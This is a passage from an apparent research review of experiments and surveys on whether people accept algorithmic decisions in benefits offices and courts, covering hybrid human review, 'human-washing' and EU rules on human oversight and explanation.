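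This reply works well for people who want an explanation, compensation or a correction, but less well for those who want a guilty person to punish, because the head of the benefits office may have done nothing wrong. But a clerk who makes an honest mistake may not deserve punishment either. The retribution gap is therefore widest for serious harms that would have been crimes if a human had caused them deliberately, and miscalculating a benefit is seldom that kind of harm. People may not even think that a decision-maker must be able to suffer to answer for a decision, since participants in the Chinese subsidy experiment rated an AI that explained itself only slightly below humans who did.

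### What each view predicts

An experiment could test these views by varying who faces consequences for a wrong refusal. The clerk and the program would have the same error rate and offer the same hearing and right of appeal. In the first arrangement, nobody faces consequences. In the second, the head of the office answers for the decision, whether the clerk or the program made it, and the clerk cannot be penalized. In the third, the clerk answers for his own mistakes and could lose his job, while the head of the office answers for the program's. The table shows when people should rate the clerk above the program under each view.

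| What people object to | Nobody answers | The head answers for both | The clerk answers for himself, the head for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody answers for the decision | No | No | No |
| The decision-maker can't be punished | No | No | Yes |

The crossed experiment needed one person to answer for both the clerk's and the program's decisions. The third arrangement deliberately changes this, so that the clerk answers in person and the program doesn't. If people are content for an institution to answer for its tools, this change should make no difference. If they want to be able to punish whoever decided, the clerk should do better only in this arrangement. People probably have a mixture of objections, so the researchers would look at whether the clerk's advantage grows between the second arrangement and the third.

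Guilt is harder to test than punishment because a clerk who is safe from any penalty can still feel guilty about a wrong refusal. People who want a decision-maker capable of guilt would therefore prefer the clerk in all three arrangements, as would people who object to machines as such. In the first group's case, changing who answers for the decision can't separate the two explanations, so their objection counts as an agent objection.

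Researchers could still test whether such people care about guilt or about something else that only humans have. They could add a clerk who is as accurate as the program but feels nothing for the claimants and never thinks about his wrong refusals afterwards. If people rate him no higher than the program, they object to indifference, which humans are capable of too. That finding would be of limited use to the benefits office, which cannot give its program a conscience, although it could replace an indifferent clerk.

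## Does human review win acceptance, and does it matter how thorough it is?

The benefits office could keep its program and have a clerk approve each refusal before the letter goes out. In a hybrid procedure like this, a human sees a machine's recommendation and makes the final decision. Unlike an appeal, it covers everyone who is refused, including those who would never complain. Spending only a few seconds on each case would cost little, so the office has a reason to find out whether the public minds a quick review.

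### A quick look by a judge

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues published two experiments on this question, with 7,651 participants. The cases involved sentencing, bail and arbitration, as in the earlier robot judge experiments. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

In an earlier version of the work, with more than 4,800 observations, participants read about a robot court with no human oversight, a human court with no algorithm, or a hybrid court (Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics [ACLE], 2025). In the human and hybrid courts, the judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly. Including a hasty human judge was a good choice, because otherwise people might have rated the hybrid court lower only because they dislike haste in any court.

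Participants rated the robot court as less fair than the human court, as in the earlier experiments. The hybrid court eliminated the gap, even when the judge's review was minimal. By contrast, in the earlier bail experiment, a machine needed both a hearing and understandable reasoning to score as well as a human judge who offered neither.

"Eliminated" means the researchers could no longer detect a difference. If each of the 4,800 observations came from a different person, with equal numbers in the five versions, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between a thorough and a brief review. Thoroughness may therefore matter a little, but probably not much.

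Other studies, including Kern's German survey, also found that people rate hybrid decisions much like those made mainly or entirely by a human. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both. People thought the AI's procedure and its treatment of those involved were less fair, but viewed the hybrid and human decisions similarly. With fewer than 90 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between hybrid and human.

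### Black liberals and the hybrid court

In the 2026 experiments, the hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version of the work, Black participants saw a smaller difference between robot and human courts than White participants did.

Distrust of human judges could explain the smaller difference, since someone who expects a judge to be biased has less to lose from replacing the judge with a machine. But it doesn't explain why adding a human reviewer fails to close the gap. If these participants objected only to the absence of a human, they should have viewed the hybrid court as favorably as the human court. Some of them may also have worried that a biased algorithm would influence the judge. Reports of racially discriminatory results from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will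 reoffend, have already caused outrage in the United States.

This is a guess about people's reasons, and subgroup results are less certain than overall results. Still, a court that relied on the average would overlook a group with particular reason to care about how courts treat defendants.

### When thoroughness does matter

Two members of the same team, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), had earlier found that the amount of human involvement matters. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, they asked 1,598 Americans about public decisions on where to send police patrols, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each decision depended on a prediction, such as whether a refugee would find work in a particular place.

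Each participant read about one of four procedures:

- **Human alone:** a human analyses the case and decides.
- **High involvement:** a computer makes a prediction, but the human always does a separate analysis before deciding.
- **Low involvement:** the decision usually rests on the computer's prediction alone, and the human only sometimes does a separate analysis.
- **Machine alone:** the computer decides, and no human can override it.

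The table gives the average fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Police patrols | School admissions | Refugee settlement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| High involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

High human involvement scored 0.36 points above low involvement, a larger gap than the 0.25 points between a human alone and a machine alone, so how thoroughly the human worked mattered a good deal here. Low involvement still scored about as high as a human alone overall, though not in school admissions.

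This result may differ from the 2026 one because low involvement meant different things in the two studies. The hasty judge in the 2026 study still looked at the case, whereas most cases in the 2023 procedure went through without any human analysis. People may care whether somebody looks at their case but not how long that person spends on it.

High involvement also gave every case two full analyses, rather than the one that a thorough judge alone would provide. Participants thought high involvement would be more accurate (5.20 out of 7) than a human alone (4.90) or low involvement (5.01). A mediation analysis suggested that this belief explained much of high involvement's advantage over a human alone.

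People expected the machine to be about as accurate as a human (4.83 against 4.90) but still rated it as less fair, so accuracy did not explain why they liked it least. In the robot judge bail experiment, however, doubts about accuracy accounted for over a quarter of the gap. The participants in 2023 may have objected to the machine because it was a machine, but they had also read that nobody could override it, which is a good reason to object to the procedure.

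The police results suggest that having a human decide isn't always enough to win acceptance. People rated an officer deciding alone no higher than a machine deciding alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser, in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested few of the city's police were Black. Yet an officer who used an algorithm and also did a full analysis scored higher than either alone. Perhaps people thought the officer and the algorithm would check each other.

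### Deciding each case or watching the machine

A human can also be involved in every case without making the decision. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a scenario, based on a system Amsterdam had planned, in which a city uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI assessed a reported home and its result triggered a warning letter. In the other, the AI only flagged the home, and a civil servant assessed the evidence and decided whether to send the letter.

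Putting the civil servant in charge raised fairness ratings by about 1.25 points on a scale from −3 to 3. This is a large effect, especially compared with the earlier loan experiment, where a bank employee who checked the cases the algorithm was unsure about made no detectable difference. Yurrita and colleagues think the results differ because the civil servant made the decision with advice from the AI, while the bank employee only supervised an algorithm. In another experiment they mention, having a human supervise every algorithmic decision had no clear effect either.

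If they are right, the hasty judge may have reassured people by having the final say, however little work went into the decision. But the rental and loan studies also differ in subject, questions and how much work the human does. Nobody has yet varied the human's power to decide while keeping the time spent on each case the same.

Participants also thought the civil servant made the process more competent, better intentioned and more principled. But with the civil servant at the end of the process, they still rated the city's intentions towards its landlords negatively (−0.49, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone).

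It is hard to say which of these beliefs made the process seem fairer. In separate mediation analyses, perceived competence accounted for 1.40 points of the difference in fairness and perceived principle for 1.23. Each is about as large as the whole difference, so they must overlap heavily. People may have formed a single good or bad impression and answered every question accordingly.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, and these interviews give a better idea of what people expect from a human. Eight said that civil servants could correct the AI's mistakes, and six said that an AI could not take account of context or let owners argue their case. A civil servant who reads a file and presses a button doesn't necessarily let the owner argue, but the interviewees seemed to expect that a human would.

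### How much people will give up for more human involvement

People may like human review but not value it much compared with other things. In December 2019, Horvath, James and colleagues asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between systems for processing work visas and parking permits (*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023). Some respondents were told that the council had little discretion over parking permits, and others that it had a lot, because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities.

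The table shows how many percentage points some of the changes added to a system's chance of being chosen.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Applicants can appeal | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Information about the algorithm is available | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | 4 | 3 | 1 |

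The two parking figures in the bottom row could be due to chance. A right of appeal had at least twice the effect of a large increase in human involvement. In the parking scenario with much discretion, people preferred systems where humans made 25% of the decision to systems where they made none, but increasing the human share further did not make the systems more popular. Some respondents may have feared that officials with more discretion would play favourites.

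These effects look tiny next to the American hiring experiment, where having a human instead of AI make the final decision added 27 points. However, every system in the British study had an administrator who "processes the application", even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision. The study therefore measured the value of more human involvement, not of having a human there at all. Read this way, its results fit those on hybrid judges, because in both cases people cared little about how much the human did. (It is also hard to picture an official making 75% of a decision, and respondents may have ignored a figure that meant little to them.)

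The British study also tested whether people value human involvement as protection against a bad algorithm. If humans make three quarters of the decision, the algorithm's accuracy should matter only about a quarter as much. For visas, that would cut the value of high accuracy from about 18 points to between 4 and 5. The value fell by only about 2 points, which could be chance. Human involvement also did little to make up for a missing right of appeal. Respondents may not have expected officials to catch the algorithm's mistakes, or they may have thought the accuracy figure described the whole system, including the officials.

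### Which part of the work to automate

In the British study, a "share" of the decision could be any part of the work. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, divided a judge's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. In 2021 they asked 269 Lithuanians how much automation, from none to complete, each stage should have to best ensure a fair verdict.

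People accepted about half a point more automation, on a five-point scale, for gathering information than for the later stages. For gathering information, 40% chose the middle level, where a computer finds and filters material and highlights what is relevant. Only 17% to 21% chose the middle level for any other stage, and a lower level was the most popular for those stages. For choosing a decision, that lower level meant the computer and the judge both rank the options, and the judge's ranking takes priority.

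Barysė and Sarel suggest that people trust computers to find information because they use search engines every day. They also suggest that people worry about judges who make up their minds early and then look only for evidence that supports their view.

A judge who briefly reviews an algorithm's recommendation leaves much of the analysis to the machine. The Lithuanian participants wanted the judge to do more, but participants in the 2026 experiments did not object to a brief review. Joint versus separate evaluation may explain the difference, since the Lithuanians could compare five levels of automation, while people who read about a single case may assume a brief review is normal. This can't be the whole explanation, because each participant in the 2023 American study also read about only one procedure, and thoroughness still affected their ratings.

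The Lithuanian sample was not representative, and more than half of the respondents had experience with the courts. Lawyers were more opposed than others to automating the last stage, carrying out the decision. They may know more about what can go wrong there, or may have an interest in keeping the work.

### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn that courts could exploit the public's indifference to how carefully a human reviews a decision. They call this human-washing, the use of nominal human review to make a flawed machine procedure look legitimate.

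Suppose the clerk who approves the program's refusals sees only a name, a monthly income and the legal limit before pressing a button. The office can truthfully write that "a member of staff reviewed your claim". If claimants respond as the participants did, they will think the process fairer, even though the woman with the overdue wages will still get no money.

The office may start with careful reviews and cut the time for each as claims pile up, without intending to deceive anyone. If public approval stays the same, managers won't be able to tell from the approval ratings that the review has become useless.

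The law can ask for more than the public does. Under European data protection rules, as Yurrita and colleagues explain, human intervention means input from someone with the competence and authority to change the algorithm's output. A clerk who can't see the payroll record may have the authority but lacks the information to use it well. (Whether a careful reviewer would catch the mistake is a separate question, and *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews how judges use algorithmic advice.)

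People do object to poor review when they are told what is wrong with it. In the British experiment on AI in government, trust fell sharply when the texts described faults such as overworked officials approving most welfare decisions without a proper review. Other faults in the texts may have mattered more than the missing review. But "brief" can sound efficient while "without a proper review" sounds negligent, so an agency that describes its own review will probably use the kinder wording.

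### A human present or someone answerable

One plausible reason a minimal review closes the gap is that people want a human to take part in the decision, even if that human adds almost nothing. This would be an agent objection, but an easy one to satisfy, because people would object only to a machine deciding alone.

Or people may infer that somebody is answerable. A judge who approves a recommendation has made a decision that others can question, criticise and overturn, whether the judge spent an hour or a minute on it. A robot court seems to have nobody answerable, so people may rate it lower for that procedural reason.

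The 2026 experiments can't separate these reasons, because the same judge could be both the human presence and the person to hold responsible. A shorter review removes neither, so both explanations predict the observed result that the human and hybrid courts score about the same and the robot court scores lower. The 2023 experiment has the same problem, because a human could reverse any decision even when involvement was low. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach list this as a limitation.

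Separating the two explanations requires the arrangement from the crossed experiment in which a machine decides alone but a human answers for it. In a court, the machine could decide every case while a chief judge, who never sees individual cases, answers to an independent council for wrong decisions. In another court, a judge could briefly review each recommendation, but nobody would have to explain the result. The table shows how fair people would be expected to find each court under each explanation.

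| Version | People want a human to take part | People want someone answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides, nobody answers | Less fair | Less fair |
| Machine decides, chief judge answers | Less fair | Fairer |
| Judge briefly reviews, nobody answers | Fairer | Less fair |
| Judge briefly reviews, chief judge answers | Fairer | Fairer |

The middle two rows matter most because the explanations make opposite predictions there. If people care about a court both being human and being accountable, these two courts should score between the other two, and whichever of them scores higher would show which quality matters more.

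As in the crossed experiment, all four texts would have to state the same error rate and right of appeal. They would also have to make clear that the chief judge takes no part in individual decisions. A benefits office might be a better setting than a court, since judges are supposed to be independent and readers may have mistaken ideas about who can punish a judge.

This experiment could be fairly small. With about 450 people in each version, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of an answerable chief judge if it closes half the gap between human and machine. This assumes that the gap is about 0.58 points on a 7-point scale, as in the robot judge bail experiment, and that ratings vary as much as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed in their calculations. Showing that answerability helps a machine more than it helps a human would take far more people, but this test doesn't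 require that.

Researchers could also add a question to the existing experiments, asking who would have to explain the decision if it turned out to be wrong. If readers of the robot version answer "nobody" and readers of both hybrid versions answer "the judge", accountability may explain much of the hybrid's success. If all of them name the court, accountability would be a less likely explanation.

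## Do answers to imagined cases predict reactions to real machine decisions?

Most participants in these experiments read about decisions affecting strangers and had nothing to lose themselves. Someone whose own rent depends on the decision might react more strongly to a machine, or might care so much about the money that they hardly mind who made it. In a few experiments, the decisions affected the participants' own pay.

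### Working for an algorithm

In February 2023 Yotam Margalit and his co-authors began a field experiment on Mechanical Turk. They invited 2,375 American workers to do paid tasks, and 1,502 of them completed the last of three survey waves. *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, from King's College London, summarises the experiment.

In the first wave, workers said how far they supported using predictive algorithms instead of humans for public decisions such as parole, food stamps and visas. They also heard about two possible jobs. One paid $3 for rating the tone of comments and supposedly suited people who are "good at seeing the bigger picture". The other paid $1 for cataloguing short texts. Three days later, the researchers varied three things at random:

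- **Who decided:** a computer algorithm or a named member of the hiring team chose the worker's job.
- **The result:** the worker got the better-paid job, or learned that they were less suitable for it.
- **What the worker read:** the job involved eight expert comments, which were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about the future of fashion.

The work was the same whatever the job was called. The last survey came four to seven days later and appeared to come from a different employer, so that workers would not connect it with the job.

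When an algorithm assigned their work, workers were less satisfied with the assignment and put in less effort. This agrees with the vignette experiments, at least in direction. It doesn't show what bothered them about the algorithm, because they may have assumed that a human would have read their earlier answers more carefully. Some complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally", but another worker wrote that "Danielle has no idea who I am" about the human who had chosen their job.

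Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on public policy. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 points on an index of support for algorithms, whereas reading positive comments about AI raised support by about 0.044 points. Allowing for sampling error, the largest estimate is consistent with an effect of up to about 0.025 points. It also made no difference whether the algorithm had given workers the job they wanted.

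Kaiser and colleagues found that people who had good experiences with algorithms were more willing to choose an algorithm. The link did not appear in the field experiment, where chance determined who had a good experience, which gives some reason to doubt that the experiences were the cause. But a single decision about two dollars is very little experience compared with years of use. Margalit and his co-authors suggest studying people whom a machine has granted or refused a visa, a permit or a benefit, which would be much closer to the welfare claimant's situation.

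Information about AI changed workers' views, and the change was still there days later. Workers who read positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Positive comments persuaded even workers who had been sceptical of AI. When asked which positive comment was most convincing, 26% of workers mentioned one about accuracy, but only 7% one about AI being more consistent than emotional or tired humans.

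The comments had little effect on views about parole or restraining orders, where support for AI was already lowest. Some workers may object to machines making such decisions however well they perform. Others may have thought that general remarks about AI's accuracy were poor evidence about parole.

### Choosing who divides the money

The workers had no say in who assigned their jobs, but Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, let participants choose between a human and an algorithm before either had made a decision about their money. They recruited 212 people, almost all students, through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Twenty acted as human decision-makers for a flat fee. The other 192 earned tokens from a coin toss, counting zeros and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test.

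These participants then saw how many tokens they and a partner had earned. Each chose whether an uninvolved person or an algorithm should divide the tokens between them, and if they disagreed, the decider was chosen at random. Participants did this six times with different partners and were paid for one randomly picked round. No division was objectively correct, since people can reasonably disagree about whether to share the proceeds of luck, effort or talent.

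Participants chose the algorithm 64% of the time. But when they later rated the decisions on 7-point scales, they rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point fairer, after adjustment for how the tokens had been divided, and were about a quarter of a point more satisfied with them. Getting the decision-maker they had chosen did not improve their ratings.

The fairness result is fragile. In another analysis, which added 134 people who had no choice of decision-maker, the human's advantage in fairness fell to about 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. But neither analysis suggests that people thought the algorithm's decisions were fairer, even though those given a choice often picked it.

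Part of the problem was how the algorithm made its decisions. Chugunova and Luhan had asked 506 people how they would divide each kind of token. For each kind separately, the algorithm picked one of their answers at random, in proportion to how common each answer was, so it sometimes mixed principles. About 13% of its decisions followed no consistent idea of fairness, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Participants rated such decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm made them. The algorithm's extra inconsistency would therefore lower its average fairness rating by 0.14 points (0.10 × 1.4), on top of the quarter point.

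The reason people chose the algorithm is less clear, but it doesn't seem to be impartiality. All the participants had picked a favourite from two paintings, and in one version of the experiment the human decision-maker knew who shared the decision-maker's taste and could favour them. Participants chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time in this version and 63.3% in the other. They do seem to have noticed the risk, because they rated decisions about a third of a point less fair when the choice of paintings was known. Claudy's participants did turn to AI to avoid a prejudiced human, but they knew for certain that the human was prejudiced.

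Participants may also have preferred many people's judgement to one person's. They read that the algorithm drew on a survey of several hundred people, while the human was a single stranger. Chugunova and Luhan found that participants' willingness to take risks was unrelated to their choice, which counts slightly against the idea that they were avoiding the risk of getting an eccentric individual. A better test would require the human to follow the same survey.

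We therefore can't attribute the algorithm's popularity to the use of real money. Most of the imagined cases in which people preferred a human concerned bail, medical treatment or other serious matters, and none of them described the algorithm as a summary of what hundreds of people think is fair. To isolate the effect of real consequences, researchers would have to give one group a real decision and another group the same decision as a hypothetical.

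### What people say and what they do

Schaap and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by Logg and Schlund that attributes the conflict between "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" to the difference between hypothetical and real judgements. If this is right, much of the aversion should disappear when people make real decisions. The first meta-analysis allows a rough check, using figures from *Descriptive Statistics*. As before, a negative d means people favoured the human.

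| Feature of the study | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants had a real incentive | −0.16 (52 results) | −0.22 (388) |
| Researchers measured behaviour | −0.14 (67) | −0.23 (373) |
| The study took place in the field | −0.25 (21) | −0.21 (419) |

The evidence as a whole doesn't show that imagined cases consistently exaggerate the preference for humans. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that this preference shrinks as studies become more realistic. The first two rows fit that conclusion, but the field studies show a slight difference in the opposite direction, and none of the three differences is statistically clear. The second meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, found that people were more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour.

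People's stated preferences can still fail to predict what they do. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast political and economic events, then offered them advice. People said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In a second study, participants preferred advice that combined the two sources. But these preferences had no effect on how much the advice persuaded them, which depended instead on how far it was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was.

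People might respond differently to advice if they first had to choose an adviser, since they would have some reason to listen to an opinion they had asked for. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) tested this in two more forecasting experiments. People tended to choose the combined human–algorithm adviser when they could, but their choice of adviser made no difference to how they revised their forecasts. Having the combined adviser available did not make them more accurate either. When they were charged for advice, people asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy from it.

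Many people don't use advice, regardless of its source. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that in three earlier studies, people revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have made them more accurate on average.

These experiments apply most directly to the clerk who reads a program's recommendation. If the clerk says in a survey that he prefers his own judgement, the office shouldn't assume that he will resist the program's errors. The claimant's position is different because she can't ignore a refusal. The relevant behaviour for her would be whether she appeals, reapplies or gives up, but the RAND researchers only asked people to predict what they would do.

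### Algorithm, program or AI

Researchers also use different names for the machine. Chen's participants read about an "algorithm", Kern's about a "computer program", Mok's about a "statistical model" and Bigman and Gray's about a "supercomputer". A reader might imagine a spreadsheet in one case and a science-fiction machine in another. The name can therefore break information equivalence even when every other word stays the same.

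In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues found that the term used for a system can affect how complex people think it is and how much they trust it. They had also suspected that such differences make research harder to replicate, since a second team might get a different result just by using another word. In two preregistered studies reported in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (2026), Chacon, Montecino and colleagues found that people consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot".

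Most names made little difference in the first meta-analysis, where the average d was −0.24 for algorithms, −0.22 for AI assistants and −0.17 for AI systems. The average for robots was much lower, at −0.83, but it came from only 13 results. The second meta-analysis instead found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the name, because researchers give robots and algorithms different tasks.

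The polls from 2026 mostly asked about "AI", while the older experiments often used another term, which makes their results harder to compare. Describing what the machine does should help more than choosing the right name for it. For example, "a program that compares your payroll records with the income limit" is more specific than "an algorithm" or "AI".

### Whether views have changed since 2020

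People probably also imagine something different now when they read such words. Chen's group ran the robot judge experiments in 2020 and 2021, and Kern's survey dates from July 2021. In February 2023, only 15% of the workers in the field experiment were familiar with ChatGPT, which had just come out. Most participants in the older studies had therefore never explained a problem to a machine and received a fluent answer.

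Readers' experience with AI could matter a lot for objections to procedure. In 2020, a reader had to trust that a computer could learn anything from what John told it. A reader in 2026 may find that easy to believe, or may remember a chatbot that confidently misunderstood a simple question. Familiarity with chatbots can also mislead people. A benefits office may still use a simple program that adds up payments and compares the total with a limit, so someone who imagines arguing with it will expect more of a hearing than the office offers.

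In the first meta-analysis, the preference for humans dropped fairly suddenly after 2020. It had been stronger in 2010–2014 (d = −0.47) than before 2010 (d = −0.33), but average d rose by 0.30 between 2015–2019 and the years from 2020. People's feelings about AI improved by 0.43 and their judgements of its competence and performance by 0.33. Their behaviour changed by only 0.13, which could be chance.

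Changes in what researchers asked about could explain some of the overall improvement. People minded AI with limited autonomy less than AI with extensive autonomy, by 0.23. If all 86 results on limited autonomy were among the 300 from the latest period, that would account for roughly 0.07 of the 0.30 improvement (86/300 × 0.23). The same calculation for comparisons with non-experts, which also favoured the AI, gives about 0.08. Together, these two changes would explain at most about half of the improvement, though other changes in what researchers studied may have contributed.

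Even so, these averages come from different questions put to different people, and they stop in 2023. Views could also move the other way. In the field experiment, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in their views on using AI for public decisions. King's College London quotes Margalit calling this an opportunity for a broad coalition, "perhaps only a temporary one". If the parties take opposing sides, people may become less open to the kind of information that changed the workers' minds.

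Asking comparable samples the same questions every year would show much more clearly whether people are getting used to machine decisions. Researchers could start by repeating the March 2021 bail experiment word for word. In experiments published in July 2026, Chen and colleagues still found that people thought a robot court was less fair than a human one, so the gap has not disappeared. But those experiments compared different procedures, so they can't show whether the 0.58-point gap from 2021 has grown or shrunk.

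## What kinds of oversight would be both accepted and effective?

A benefits office could reassure claimants by having a clerk glance at each refusal, even if the clerk never found a mistake. A second team that rechecked a random sample of refusals against the original payroll records would find mistakes, but claimants would have little reason to think better of the office because they would never see the team at work. An office that wants both to reassure claimants and to make fewer mistakes has to measure each separately, because success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

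Making oversight acceptable can conflict with making it effective. A claimant who believes that a careful person has reviewed her file has less reason to appeal. In the RAND survey, far more people expected to complain about a benefits algorithm than about human officials. If a token human review removed that difference, the benefits office would hear about fewer of its mistakes.

### What European law requires

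Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, have the person's explicit consent, or are authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would probably rely on the third, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards.

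Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a clerk really reviews a refusal. Regulators don't accept token involvement, such as a clerk who only presses a button, but somebody first has to discover that the clerk does nothing more. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily.

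The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position on the wider package, but that negotiations could not start until the European Parliament agreed its own. The existing text of Article 22 still applies.

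The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that affect access to essential public services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

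These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the benefits office's, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. For systems already in use by then, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An office that already uses AI could therefore have more than three and a half years before it must comply with Article 14.

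Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a human has the final say (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so an office could argue that it doesn't owe anyone an explanation yet.

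The consumer organisation BEUC, in BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. For the claimant with the overdue wages, that would mean seeing the income figure. "Main elements" ought to include it, but Article 86 does not say so, and it creates no right of appeal. (The AI Act may not cover her at all. A program that only applies fixed rules written by people probably doesn't count as AI, whereas Article 22 covers any automated processing.)

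### Can people do what the law asks of them?

The laws assume that people assigned to oversee a machine can do so. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it when it is right. The policies can then do harm, because the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm and leaves a junior official to take the blame when it fails.

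Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Rare mistakes make the task harder. According to the participant instructions in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of how to design oversight work, organisations use AI only where it performs very well, so overseers have great difficulty detecting its errors. A clerk who has confirmed two hundred correct refusals in a row may not look closely at the next one.

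Much of the evidence supports Green. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. Participants started from the score and adjusted too little. The paper also cites dermatologists who became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and judges in Kentucky who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool but later returned to their old habits. A clerk could likewise accept bad recommendations or come to ignore good ones.

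In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking an AI's suggestions were less likely to correct them when doing so took a small amount of extra work. Their attitudes to AI were a better predictor of their performance than demographic factors such as age or sex. An office can create the same problem by accident if clerks can confirm a refusal with one click but have to write a paragraph to overturn it. If the office later trains a new version of the program on the clerks' decisions, the new version will also learn the mistakes they let through.

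The most encouraging results come from debt cases. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but somebody should still check the creditor's paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with AI help were generally more accurate than those without it. Accuracy rose from 78% to just under 90% on whether the debtor's last payment was recent enough for the creditor to sue, and from 86% to about 95% on the balance when the lender wrote off the debt.

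But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, reviewers who saw it tended to do slightly worse than unassisted reviewers on the same cases. AI can therefore make reviewers better overall while making its own mistakes harder to catch. Those mistakes may fall mostly on particular groups, such as people whose employers pay them late.

These findings support a narrower version of Green's argument. The debt reviewers could check specific facts against documents, which a judge can't do with a risk score. Officials may be able to oversee a machine when they can check its work, and most of a benefits office's work can be checked. In the debt study, the overseer also had an AI assistant, unlike a clerk who has to catch a machine's mistakes unaided.

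*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. We know much less about clerks who review real files for years under pressure from a manager to clear a backlog.

### What each safeguard can do

For each safeguard, the table compares the effect on acceptance in the earlier experiments with how it could affect the decisions themselves. The figures come from different studies and use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the safeguards.

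| Safeguard | Objection it meets | Effect on acceptance | Does it improve decisions? | How it becomes nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hearing** | Procedural | Adds about 0.3 points out of 7, for humans and machines alike | It can, if it brings out facts that the decider then uses | Nobody acts on what the claimant says |
| **Reasons** | Procedural, and outcome if they show that the refusal is right | Reasons about the person's own case add about 1.2 points out of 7 for a machine | Only if they let the claimant spot a mistake | The letter cites "the current regulations" |
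| **Appeal** | Procedural and outcome | Adds 9 to 16 percentage points to a system's chance of being chosen | Yes, but mainly for those who appeal | The reviewer sees only the program's figures, or can't overturn them |
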